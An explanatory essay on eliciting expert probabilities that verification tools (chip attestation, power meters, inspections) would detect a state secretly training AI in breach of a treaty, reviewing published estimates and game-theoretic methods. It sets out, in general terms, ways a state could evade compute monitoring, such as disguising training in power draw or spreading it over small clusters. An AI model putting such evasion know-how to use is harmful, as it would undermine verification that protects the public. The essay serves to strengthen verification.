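# Structured expert elicitation of detection probabilities for AI treaty verification

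## What would the experts be estimating, and why ask them?

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for turning experts' knowledge into probability distributions and combining them. Engineers and regulators use it when a decision requires a number that can't be computed from existing data, such as the chance that a rarely tested reactor part will fail or that a particular volcano will erupt. A treaty limiting artificial intelligence would also need such a number, namely the chance that the other parties would notice if one party broke the treaty.

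No such treaty is in force, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. MIRI expects catastrophe if AI development continues as it is. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and inference is the later running of the finished model for its users. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) for months, so an agreement could forbid any training run above a set number of arithmetic operations.

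AI treaties face an old problem in arms control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them behind. Each side therefore needs a way to detect breaches that works even against a government with money, engineers and control of its own buildings.

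### Three verification layers

A verification layer is one independent means of checking compliance. Baker and colleagues count six, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers and spies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, four include mechanisms built into the chip, and four include devices outside the chip, such as power meters.

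Chip attestation is a signed report from an AI chip, or from hardware attached to it, about where it is or what it has computed. Location is easier to attest than computation. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, announced on November 30, 2026 that its tool for verifying chips' identity and location covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that it will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in a pending US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a congressman says Nvidia staff told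 him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The key is the weak point if a state tries to cheat. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and faking the location. Attesting to what a chip has computed is further off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judged that as of April 2026 a version able to resist a state still needed research, and noted that the secure mode on existing GPUs did not yet support work spread over many of them.

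Power monitoring relies on the regular rhythm of a large training run. The chips compute together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the building's electricity draw rises and falls with them. Inference has no steady rhythm because it answers users at irregular moments. The verifier's own meter on the supply cable could detect the training rhythm without relying on the operator's software. Ansari rated power monitoring deployable for coarse detection, and near-term for telling AI training from other heavy computing. Several technical papers have since tested the second task, on single GPUs or in simulation. It is harder to tell from a meter how much computation took place than what kind it was. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly.

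On-site inspection is the oldest of these methods and the only one that could start almost at once. Inspectors visit a data centre, count chips, match serial numbers against records and look for tampering, but they can be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly shipped servers to China and set out non-working replicas for the inspectors, with the right labels and serial-number stickers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald still rate inspection "High" for effectiveness, and advise inspectors to check that the machines run.

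"High" is a word, though, and "deployable" describes whether a tool can go into service at all. Neither is the chance of catching anybody.

### What a detection probability is

Detection probability is the chance that a verification tool flags a specified violation within a specified time, given that the violation takes place, or P(flag within time T | violation V). The tool, the violation, the time limit and what counts as a flag all need to be defined before the number means much. Defining the violation includes saying whether it is, for example, a forbidden training run or chips missing from a warehouse, at what scale, and over what period. Defining a flag includes saying whether an automatic alarm counts as detection, or only an alarm that inspectors follow up and confirm.

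A target question is one whose answer is wanted but unknown. A usable one might be: "Suppose a state spends six months training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in a data centre that it has declared to be doing only inference. What is the chance that the power meter there raises an alarm, and that inspectors confirm it, before the run ends?"

A single detection rate for power monitoring leaves out most of the information, because the rate depends heavily on whether and how the operator hides training and on how long the monitoring lasts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre with a meter on its power supply. When the operator hid nothing, the method flagged at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings. The strongest of eight disguises, which varied the amount of work in each training step, reduced the five-minute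 figure to as low as 27%. With a full day of readings, the method caught at least 87% of runs disguised that way.

The one-day figure also shows that experts would far overestimate detection of long runs if they treated short windows as independent and multiplied the chances of escaping each one. A day has 288 five-minute windows. If each gave an independent 27% chance of detection, a day-long run would have almost no chance of escaping. Yet up to 13% of them did escape, presumably because a disguise that works for a particular run keeps working.

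Detection probability is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of a flag when there is no violation. A tool that is always in alarm has a detection probability of 100% but is worthless, and a monitor can end up close to this by accident. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to one GPU and built a monitor from recordings of its permitted work. With complete recordings, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. With recordings of text generation only, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU sat idle, and 164 of the 188 episodes began with the alarm already on. Even the monitor built from complete recordings would be a burden at scale. One false alarm is weak evidence for a rate, but at one per 8.8 hours, 100,000 GPUs with a probe each would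 set off about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

The probability that a state cheats at all is a question for intelligence analysts and political scientists, since a chip engineer has no special knowledge of it. A government needs that probability, the detection probability and the false-alarm rate to interpret a year without alarms. Suppose it gives a 5% chance that its rival will cheat this year, and the false-alarm rate over the year is 1%. If the detection probability is 90%, a year without alarms lowers the chance that the rival cheated to about 0.5%. If the detection probability is 50%, the chance falls only to about 2.6%, roughly five times as high. The government's 5% already accounts for the rival's honesty, so an expert who lets a hunch about that honesty influence the detection estimate causes it to be counted twice.

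### Why nobody can look the number up

Detection rates are usually learned by counting violations and how many of them were caught. Without a treaty, there are no violations to count. The US and China have so far taken two diplomatic steps, neither of which caps training. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported the first in September, a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents. The second is an understanding that humans should control major military decisions, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government has explained how it will work.

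A treaty would not fix this quickly, either. Most violations that inspectors miss go unrecorded, so nobody would know the total needed to calculate a detection rate. Nuclear inspection has the same gap after decades of practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which Avellar and Grunewald attribute partly to its heavy reliance on inspecting facilities. That failure involved a different technology, and a detection rate can't be calculated from a single case.

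Experiments can partly substitute for a historical record, and they made real progress in 2026. In April, Ansari wrote that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use, but by November several did. The trials are still small, and few test an operator who is trying hard to evade detection. Kimpson used one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and did not test an operator who tunes the disguise against the detector. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real multi-GPU site and used synthetic data instead.

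In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current of a single GPU running many different programs and told training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tried disguising the training. The disguise that was hardest to detect updates only a small part of the model and hides the updates among decoy inference. A detector trained on other disguises but not this one caught it 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. When they added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power at each update, detection rose again to at least 98%. No single figure here is the detection probability, because each holds only for the detector and disguises tested, and a real evader could respond to the new rule. A state that can choose its evasion route, or general way of hiding a violation, has good reason to avoid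 the one the verifier prepared for.

Hidden training may not even need a clever disguise. In another of Kimpson's tests, the recordings used to set the monitor's alarm threshold included eighteen five-second samples of training, a minute and a half in all. Detection of one kind of hidden training dropped to zero, and the monitor raised no false alarms on permitted work, so a verifier watching for them would have seen no sign of trouble. No current probe will show whether a real inspector would miss that minute and a half, because that depends on people and procedures.

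The relevant knowledge is spread across several professions. Hardware engineers know how hard it is to extract a key, former inspectors know what a host government can do to a visit, and people who run data centres know what a meter would pick up from behind a building's batteries and cooling equipment. Nobody has data covering all of this, and any published numerical estimate lacks it too. A government that signs a treaty has in effect decided that its chance of catching the other side is high enough, even if nobody gave a number. Asking experts in a fixed and documented way at least lets others challenge that number and the reasons for it.

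### Probabilities that people state

An expert supplies a subjective probability, which is their degree of belief, from 0 to 1, given what they know. Unlike the frequency with which a die shows a six, a subjective probability can differ between two well-informed people without either having made an arithmetic error.

Estimating detection is complicated because the expert is uncertain about a quantity that is itself a probability. The expert can imagine a hundred states attempting the same violation under the same conditions, and estimate how many of them the tool would flag. The expert will be unsure of that number and can express the uncertainty in quantiles, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If an expert gives 10, 45 and 80 for these, they think there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 10, an equal chance that it is above or below 45, and a 5% chance that it is above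 80. The range from 10 to 80 is a 90% interval. It is wide, but on present evidence an expert would need to justify a much narrower one.

Are such intervals any good? Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: 90% intervals should contain the truth about nine times in ten. Suppose an analyst puts ten questions with known answers to an expert, who gives a 90% interval for each, and six of the ten contain the truth. Bad luck could account for that, but not easily. If each interval really had an independent 90% chance of success, six or fewer hits would turn up only about once in eighty such tests. The likelier explanation is overconfidence, meaning intervals too narrow for what the expert actually knows. (Eight hits out of ten would prove very little, since a perfectly calibrated expert scores eight or fewer about a quarter of the time. Ten questions make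 a blunt instrument.)

For a treaty, errors at the low end do most of the damage. If four in ten true values fall outside the experts' intervals, split evenly between the two sides, then a minister who reads a "5th percentile" of 10 as a near-worst case would be wrong about 20% of the time, because the true figure would be lower. Besides being well calibrated, intervals need to be narrow enough to be useful, since an expert who answers "between 0 and 100" to every question of this kind always captures the true value but provides no information.

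Analysts use three families of methods to try to get better estimates from experts than a casual question would produce. In Cooke's classical model, the analyst tests experts on seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers the analyst knows or soon will, and gives the better scorers more weight in the combined answer. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts in a workshop first make their own judgments and then work with a facilitator to agree on one distribution for the group. In Delphi panels, experts give estimates in rounds and see each other's answers between rounds. In a variant called the IDEA protocol, experts investigate, discuss and estimate twice, and the analyst then aggregates the second estimates.

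All of them have the same limitation. An analyst can test experts only on questions with known answers, and the question that matters most for a treaty has none. "How many of 188 hidden training episodes did a current probe on one GPU catch?" is a fair seed question for anyone who has not seen the result. An expert might answer that and twenty similar questions very well, and still badly misjudge the probe's chance of catching a government that has spent two years preparing to beat it.

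## How are detection estimates for AI agreements made today?

Most published estimates come from a few authors who think the problem through and write down their conclusions. As of December 2026, a search of preprints found no study in which a panel used Cooke's classical model, SHELF, Delphi or IDEA to estimate the detection probability of an AI verification layer. The search could easily have missed a consultant's report, and a government may have run such a panel in secret. Similar methods have been used elsewhere in AI research. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) draws on two expert elicitations about AI-assisted cyberattacks, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a variant of Delphi to put probabilities on the claims in a developer's argument that its system is safe.

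Current judgments about AI treaties take the form of estimates of hidden chips, some interviews, a few sets of grades, and phrases such as "highly unlikely". Most come from people who know the subject well, but very few describe a detection probability. The closest is a remark in a comment thread.

### Plan A's estimate of hidden compute

The most prominent estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China bring nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit, and put off superintelligence until 2040. In a supplement on covert projects, the group assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the US competently carries out the plan's policies. It estimates that China could then covertly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI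 computing power (an 80% interval) by the start of the deal without the US getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents (the field's unit of computing power, based on Nvidia's H100 chip). In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

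This is an amount of hardware, and converting it to a detection probability requires an extra assumption. Suppose there is a sharp ceiling on what China can hide, so that anything below it escapes detection and anything above it produces unambiguous evidence. If the interval also leaves out 10% of the probability at each end, the US would have a 90% chance of catching an attempt to hide 1.4% of world compute and a 10% chance of catching an attempt to hide 0.1%. These probabilities depend on the sharp ceiling, which is invented. A state can usually hide more by accepting more risk, so a Chinese planner who would tolerate a 5% chance of exposure would hide less than one who would tolerate 50%. The interval doesn't specify that risk, so nobody can use it to calculate the chance of detecting any particular amount of hidden hardware.

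"Unambiguous evidence" is also a high threshold. An inconsistent sales record might be enough to prompt an inspection without being unambiguous. China could presumably hide less without arousing any suspicion than it could without producing unambiguous evidence.

The estimate covers only the diversion of the chips, and the covert project would then have to run for years without anyone noticing. The team told readers that the 1.5 million figure makes no allowance for detection. This puzzled one reader, because the supplement's wording about unambiguous evidence seemed to have allowed for it already. In another exchange, the team said that a project of the size in the scenario would "very likely" be detected even without better lie detectors and auditing technology, though they were less sure of that. They did not give a numerical probability or say by when it would be detected.

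The estimate changed again when it reached a wider audience. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, presented it as the ability to track down 98.5% of existing chips. This is a share of chips, though readers could easily mistake it for a 98.5% chance of catching a cheat. Alexander goes on to assume that China has hidden the other 1.5% and is training a military AI on it, which would be a violation that the search for chips had missed.

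Alexander also writes that the US could be confident of having at least 98.5% of *China's* chips under audit, whereas the supplement's percentages are shares of the world's computing power. That makes a large difference. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million attributed to China. On that count, 1.4% of the world's chips would be about 283,000, or a quarter of China's. (Chips differ in power and both totals will have changed before any deal, so the quarter is only an illustration.)

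The scenario was probably right to estimate an amount, because its writers needed to know how far a hidden project could get. Alexander reports their conclusion that such a project would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. A government that hopes to deter cheating through the threat of exposure also needs to estimate the probability of detection.

The AI Futures Project calls the modelling its current best guess, and says that many on the team had different intuitions while writing and that they remain substantially uncertain. A single interval doesn't show how they disagreed. Every member may have privately held a range of about 0.1% to 1.4%, or half may have expected about 0.2% and the other half about 1.2%, and the group chose a range that covered both. In the second case, they probably disagree about some fact that could be investigated, such as how far sales records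 can be trusted.

The team's track record is weak evidence of good judgment about hiding chips from a foreign intelligence service. Alexander credits Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, with "eerie accuracy" in forecasts for 2021 to 2025, but those forecasts were about AI.

### Two other estimates of missing chips

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, puts a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster by subtracting traceable chips from the total. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the total, several times the top of Plan A's range. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because theirs covers chips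 that outsiders cannot trace from public information, while Plan A's covers chips that a state could hide from a competent adversary looking for them.

Chip smuggling is a useful case because people are actually evading the controls. According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), a think tank's announcement of work by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips may have been smuggled into China in 2024. The range comes from open-source evidence and a probabilistic model. This is again an estimate of an amount, but it could be combined with a count of seizures to calculate a detection rate. If the authorities had intercepted 5,000 chips that year (an invented figure), they would have caught a third of the traffic if 10,000 got through, and between 2% and 3% if 200,000 did. Even with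 a perfect record of seizures, the detection rate would therefore be uncertain by a factor of more than ten.

### What eighteen interviews collected

Baker and colleagues consulted experts in 18 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works from a prepared list of questions but varies them from person to person. They found interviewees through their professional networks, among researchers whose papers they had reviewed, and through recommendations from earlier interviewees. They looked for knowledge of computer security, hardware, machine learning and AI policy. They used the interviews to check their findings, with the experts pointing out errors and omissions or answering narrow technical questions.

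A few of the interview questions come close to elicitation. One is how likely it is that Confidential Computing, a security mode that protects data while the chip is working on it, is securely implemented on H100s. The interview protocol doesn't require a numerical answer, so an expert could reply "fairly likely" instead of "70%". Even if every expert had given a number, the answers couldn't be averaged, because the questions varied with each person's field. The interviewers could also show experts draft figures summarising each mechanism's reliability and ask whether any mechanism was miscategorised. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in a draft, but a bad way to get an independent estimate, since people who are asked to correct an assessment tend to stay close to it.

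Baker and colleagues made the detection judgments themselves. For each mechanism, they assessed the probability of quickly detecting a violation by "a highly motivated major government", along with false alarms, confidentiality, security, cost and setup time. They worked out how such a government might evade the mechanism, improved the design and assessed it again, repeating this until going further would have taken a substantial research project. They listed a mechanism if it at least plausibly met all the criteria, or if it strengthened another that did.

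That would be most of a target question if it put a number on "quickly" and defined the violation more exactly. The main verdicts, however, are given in words. Whistleblower programmes have "unclear effectiveness", depending on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The layers in and around the chip will probably be open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Verdicts like these are hardest to use where they matter most because, as the researchers point out, a state would attack whichever part of the scheme is least likely to expose it.

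They explain their reasons more fully than most published judgments on detection do, setting out possible attacks and countermeasures at length. But the interviews can't show how many of the eighteen would have agreed with a given verdict, or how far apart their views were, because each interview was different. The interviewees are also anonymous, so nobody else can check whether those who sounded most certain had been right about similar things before.

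### Grades and phrases

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates human sources, such as spies, whistleblowers and interviews, "High" for feasibility and ready in under a year. Like Ansari's "deployable", these ratings describe readiness, not the probability of detecting a violation, although grades look more like measurements than verdicts in prose do.

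Koopmanschap and Barten come much closer to grading detection. They judge whether each measure works on facilities of four sizes, from 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, both with and without concealment. They conclude that unconcealed facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, but that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if a state conceals them. A grade of "works" could mean a 60% or a 95% chance of detection, and these would have very different effects on a government considering cheating.

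*How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its 10,000 threshold rests on a single analysis. Joshua Clymer's classifier for identifying data centres found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample. A classifier that detects half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The test also provides little evidence about deliberate concealment, which Koopmanschap and Barten list as under-investigated, so their grades are least supported in the case that matters most for a treaty.

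MIRI's "highly unlikely" is about hiding a training run by splitting it among small clusters. MIRI's draft agreement requires registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, but an evader could try to stay under the limit by linking thousands of smaller clusters through the internet. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a researcher describes a simulation of such networks that led to a rule change, which would limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their computing power. The change would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many sites. With this and the agreement's other measures, the researcher thinks it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep the operation secret.

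One reader may take the phrase to mean a 1% chance of escaping detection, and another 10%. It also has no time limit, so it could refer to a month of secrecy or to the whole training run. The simulation doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it models how well scattered chips would train a model and leaves out the chance that someone finds them. The case for detection rests on three arguments: states would have tracked down most chips at the start, an inspection of one site might reveal links to the rest, and tens of thousands of sites would need visits from technicians, any of whom might talk.

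MIRI's point about technicians may be strong, but it depends on how likely each technician is to report the network, and MIRI doesn't give a number for that. Suppose that 1,000 people service the network and each has the same independent chance of reporting it. If that chance is 1 in 100, at least one report is practically certain. At 1 in 1,000 the probability falls to 63%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is a little under 10%. A security service would also pick its technicians for loyalty and watch them afterwards, so their decisions would hardly be independent. People who have run whistleblower programmes or worked in counter-intelligence might have useful opinions about which of these chances is closest, and an elicitation could collect them.

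There is at least one published percentage for detection itself. When the AI Futures Project launched Plan A, a commenter wrote that espionage was "over 70% likely" to uncover a covert project under a different treaty, in which the great powers would dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips. The commenter didn't explain where the 70% came from. It may be a good guess, but the commenter set no deadline for the discovery, so if such a treaty were signed and a covert project stayed hidden for five years, nobody could say whether the guess had been wrong.

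## How should the question be put when the cheating state chooses its route?

Adding a deadline wouldn't be enough to make the commenter's 70% clear, because readers would still have to guess how large the covert project was and how hard the state was trying to hide it. The question "How likely is power monitoring to catch a cheater?" is worse, because one expert might picture a company that slips a small training run into a permitted data centre, and another a government that has spent two years preparing. If the first answers 90% and the second 30%, nobody can tell whether they disagree about power monitoring.

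A usable question describes the cheating attempt in enough detail that someone who later had all the records could tell whether the tool had caught it. Most of the work in writing one is adding the details that a short version leaves out.

### From a bad question to a usable one

The size of the violation is the most obvious gap. Nuclear analysts already specify it. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* describes a simulation that estimates detection probabilities for diverted amounts from zero up to two "significant quantities" (one significant quantity is roughly enough for a bomb). For AI, size means the number of chips and how long they run.

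The question should also state the period over which detection is to be judged. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines "detection time" as the longest time that may pass between the diversion of a given amount of nuclear material and its detection, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. In a data-audit example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in any control it checks. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. An expert asked only how good the audits are could honestly give either figure.

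The right length for the period depends on how much warning the other parties need. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumes work catches up faster the later it starts. In the paper's illustrative example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch the leader if it resumes work at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it does so two years later. An alarm nine months after the cheating began would come in time in the first case but too late in the second.

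If the question leaves the evader's resources vague, experts may average over strong and weak evaders, which can reverse the answer. Brown and Cox (2011) illustrate this with invented figures in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In their pooled record, terrorist attacks of type A succeed 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%, so A looks like the bigger danger. But both elite and ordinary attackers do better with B. Elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% with A and 10% with B. A looks more successful in the pooled record because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary ones nearly all the B attacks. A record that mixed chip smugglers with governments could mislead a treaty panel in the same way.

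The question also has to specify what inspectors may do and what the cheating state knows about the monitoring. Only alarms that start after the cheating begins should count, because in one of Kimpson's tests the alarm was usually already on by then.

Finally, the answer is a count out of 100 imagined attempts, which have to differ in some way, or the tool would catch all of them or none. With these gaps filled (all the figures are invented), the question becomes:

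> A state has declared that one of its data centres runs only finished models. For 180 days it secretly uses 20,000 H100-equivalents there to train a model above the treaty's limit. It has had two years to prepare, $1 billion for concealment and the help of its intelligence service. It knows how the verifier's power meter works, but not what sets off the alarm. Inspectors control the meter and may enter the building at 48 hours' notice. Imagine 100 such attempts, by different states at different sites. In how many would the meter raise a new alarm within 90 days, and inspectors then confirm undeclared training within another 30 days?

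Each expert answers with percentiles for the count. Nobody will ever observe those 100 attempts, but a team playing the cheating state could stage a few at a real site, and everyone would already know how to classify the results.

Three sizes, two periods and four evasion routes produce 24 questions, and a second verification layer would add more. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism assessment was much more detailed. It divided an attack into 17 stages and needed at least 5,448 separate probabilities for each of 28 biological agents, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*. A treaty panel with two days of experts' time would probably have to settle for one or two sizes and a single period.

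### What goes wrong with a single probability

The rewritten question covers only one evasion route, the undeclared use of a declared data centre. The IAEA, by contrast, intends its nuclear safeguards to cover every plausible path to bomb material, including paths through secret facilities, as Arno (2022) explains in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*. For AI, Baker and colleagues split verification into subgoals that convert easily into four generic evasion routes. A state can lie about what a declared cluster did, truthfully declare something that breaks the rules and hope that nobody notices, use a declared cluster for undeclared work, or run an undeclared cluster. A panel can work at this level of detail without giving states instructions for cheating.

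If the question names no route, each expert has to average over the routes privately. Suppose verifiers would catch 80% of attempts on one route, 50% on another and 20% on a third. An expert who thinks the state equally likely to take any of them would answer 50%. An expert who thinks the state knows these rates would expect it to take the third route, and would answer 20%. Two experts who agree on all three rates could therefore give different answers, and the analyst would mistake a disagreement about how the state chooses its route for one about the technology.

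Baker and colleagues propose the rule that a verification regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest subgoal, because a cheating state needs to get past only one. They note that the rule assumes nothing else, such as cost, pushes the state towards a riskier route. It also ignores that the state could spread small violations over several subgoals, which could make detection more or less likely.

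Applying the rule to experts' estimates is harder than it looks, because the experts are unsure of every rate. Take two routes, and suppose an expert thinks that the detection rate on each is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, independently of the other. The mean is 0.5 for both, so an analyst who collects the means and picks the lower one reports 0.5. A state that knows the true rates does better. It faces 0.8 only if both routes have that rate, which has a one in four chance, and otherwise it faces 0.2:

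0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35

With five such routes the figure falls to about 0.22, while the lowest mean is still 0.5.

The state could gain as much from learning one route's detection rate as from learning both. If it learns only the first rate, it can take that route when the rate is 0.2 and the other route when it is 0.8. Half the time it faces a rate of 0.2, and half the time it faces an unknown rate that averages 0.5, so the overall average is again 0.35.

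To allow for a state that picks the route with the lowest detection probability, the analyst can collect a full distribution for each route, draw one value from each, record the lowest, and average the results over thousands of draws. The draws have to reflect whether the probabilities rise and fall together. Suppose there are two routes, and each is equally likely to have a detection probability of 0.2 or 0.8. If both depend on the same unknown fact, such as how loyal the state's staff are, they may always be equal, and the state then faces 0.5 on average whichever route it picks. If one is 0.2 whenever the other is 0.8, a state that knows which is which always faces 0.2. The analyst therefore also needs to ask the experts, "Suppose you learned that verifiers catch 80 of 100 attempts on the first route. What would you now say about the second?"

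### Can experts predict which route a state would take?

A government may still want one overall figure, which requires the probability that the cheating state takes each route. Asking experts for these probabilities directly is controversial. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the bioterrorism assessment, in which experts had supplied probabilities for terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use. The committee called exclusive reliance on such judgments "inappropriate" for an intelligent adversary, and said that the probability of an adversary's choice should be an output of the analysis, not an input. It objected partly because the probabilities did not change with new information. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the assessment would still use the same probability that terrorists would choose it.

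Brown and Cox argue that a forecast of an opponent's choice can become wrong because the opponent learns of it. If analysts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely and the attacker gets hold of the list, he might avoid the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He would then choose the middle one, and the attacks the analysts thought most likely would have no chance of happening. A treaty panel that published its detection rates by route could have a similar effect. The rates might stay accurate, unless the experts' reasons helped the state improve its disguise, but any forecast of the state's choice would be out of date.

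Keeping the forecast secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because the attacker may learn for himself whether a plan will work. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, so analysts expect the attacker to choose B. But if he can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that he will learn it won't and switch to A. Although the analysts estimated both success rates correctly, their recommendation to defend only against B would save an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 576,000 if the same budget were split between defences against both plans.

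Ezell, who had defended using expert probabilities in terrorism analysis, replied that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have.

Questions that begin "suppose the state takes this route" avoid much of this dispute, because experts don't have to predict the route. Some of it remains, since the state still decides how much effort to put into the disguise and when to begin. The National Research Council's chapter on the assessment recommends evaluating hypothetical attacks designed to beat the defences, and notes that this gives a conservative estimate without forecasting what terrorists will do. The equivalent for a treaty is to report the detection rate on the route where detection is least likely. That is a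 sensible basis for planning, but it could lead a government to reject a good treaty because of a route so slow or expensive that no state would use it.

Adversarial risk analysis is an attempt to improve on assuming the worst case. Ríos Insua, Banks and two co-authors describe it in a chapter of *Expert Judgement in Risk and Decision Analysis*, edited by Hanea, Nane and colleagues (2021). The analyst asks experts about the opponent's aims and beliefs, then works out what such an opponent would do. In the chapter's example, an attacker decides whether to strike after seeing whether the defender has put up defences. A failed attack is worth 0 to him, a successful one 1, and not attacking something in between. He attacks if he thinks his chance of success is greater than the value of not attacking. The expert is unsure of both quantities, so gives a distribution for each. For instance, the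 expert judges that the attacker would put his chance of success between 50% and 100% against an undefended target, and between 10% and 40% against a defended one. The analyst doesn't ask the expert for the probability of attack but calculates it by simulating many possible attackers, which gives 92% without defences and 43% with them.

Something similar exists for nuclear inspection. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, have experts grade each step towards bomb material for difficulty, time and cost, which yields an attractiveness score *d* for each path, with the best path scoring 1. If β is the chance of escaping detection and *b* is how much exposure would hurt, the state's expected payoff from a path is

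*d*β − *b*(1 − β).

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither the state nor the inspectorate would gain by departing alone.

Suppose the first two of the three routes, with detection rates of 80% and 50%, have *d* = 1, while the third, with a rate of 20%, is slow and has *d* = 0.4. The payoff formula then gives 0.2 − 0.8*b*, 0.5 − 0.5*b* and 0.32 − 0.2*b*. The second route is best for the state if *b* is below 0.6, and the third if it is above. If experts think *b* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, there is a 60% chance that the state takes the second route and a 40% chance that it takes the third. The overall detection probability is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%. A state that doesn't much fear exposure accepts a riskier route to save time, which is the first exception Baker and colleagues allow to their rule.

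The 38% still depends on the assumption that the state knows the detection rates. An analyst could instead ask experts what the state *believes* the rates to be, but this would take more questions and more guesswork. For secret facilities, even the verifier's own rates are hard to get. Listner and colleagues call this an unsolved task. The simplest of their four suggestions is to use the 10% chance of escaping detection achievable at declared facilities, a figure they admit is almost impossible to validate.

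Simulations by Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues give only weak evidence that the extra complexity is worthwhile. They report that their estimates varied far less than direct ones, but they represented the direct estimates with a deliberately vague distribution. The variance they give for their own method, about 0.00002, is just what random error would produce in a simulation of 10,000 runs. It would shrink with more runs, so it is not evidence that the expert is right.

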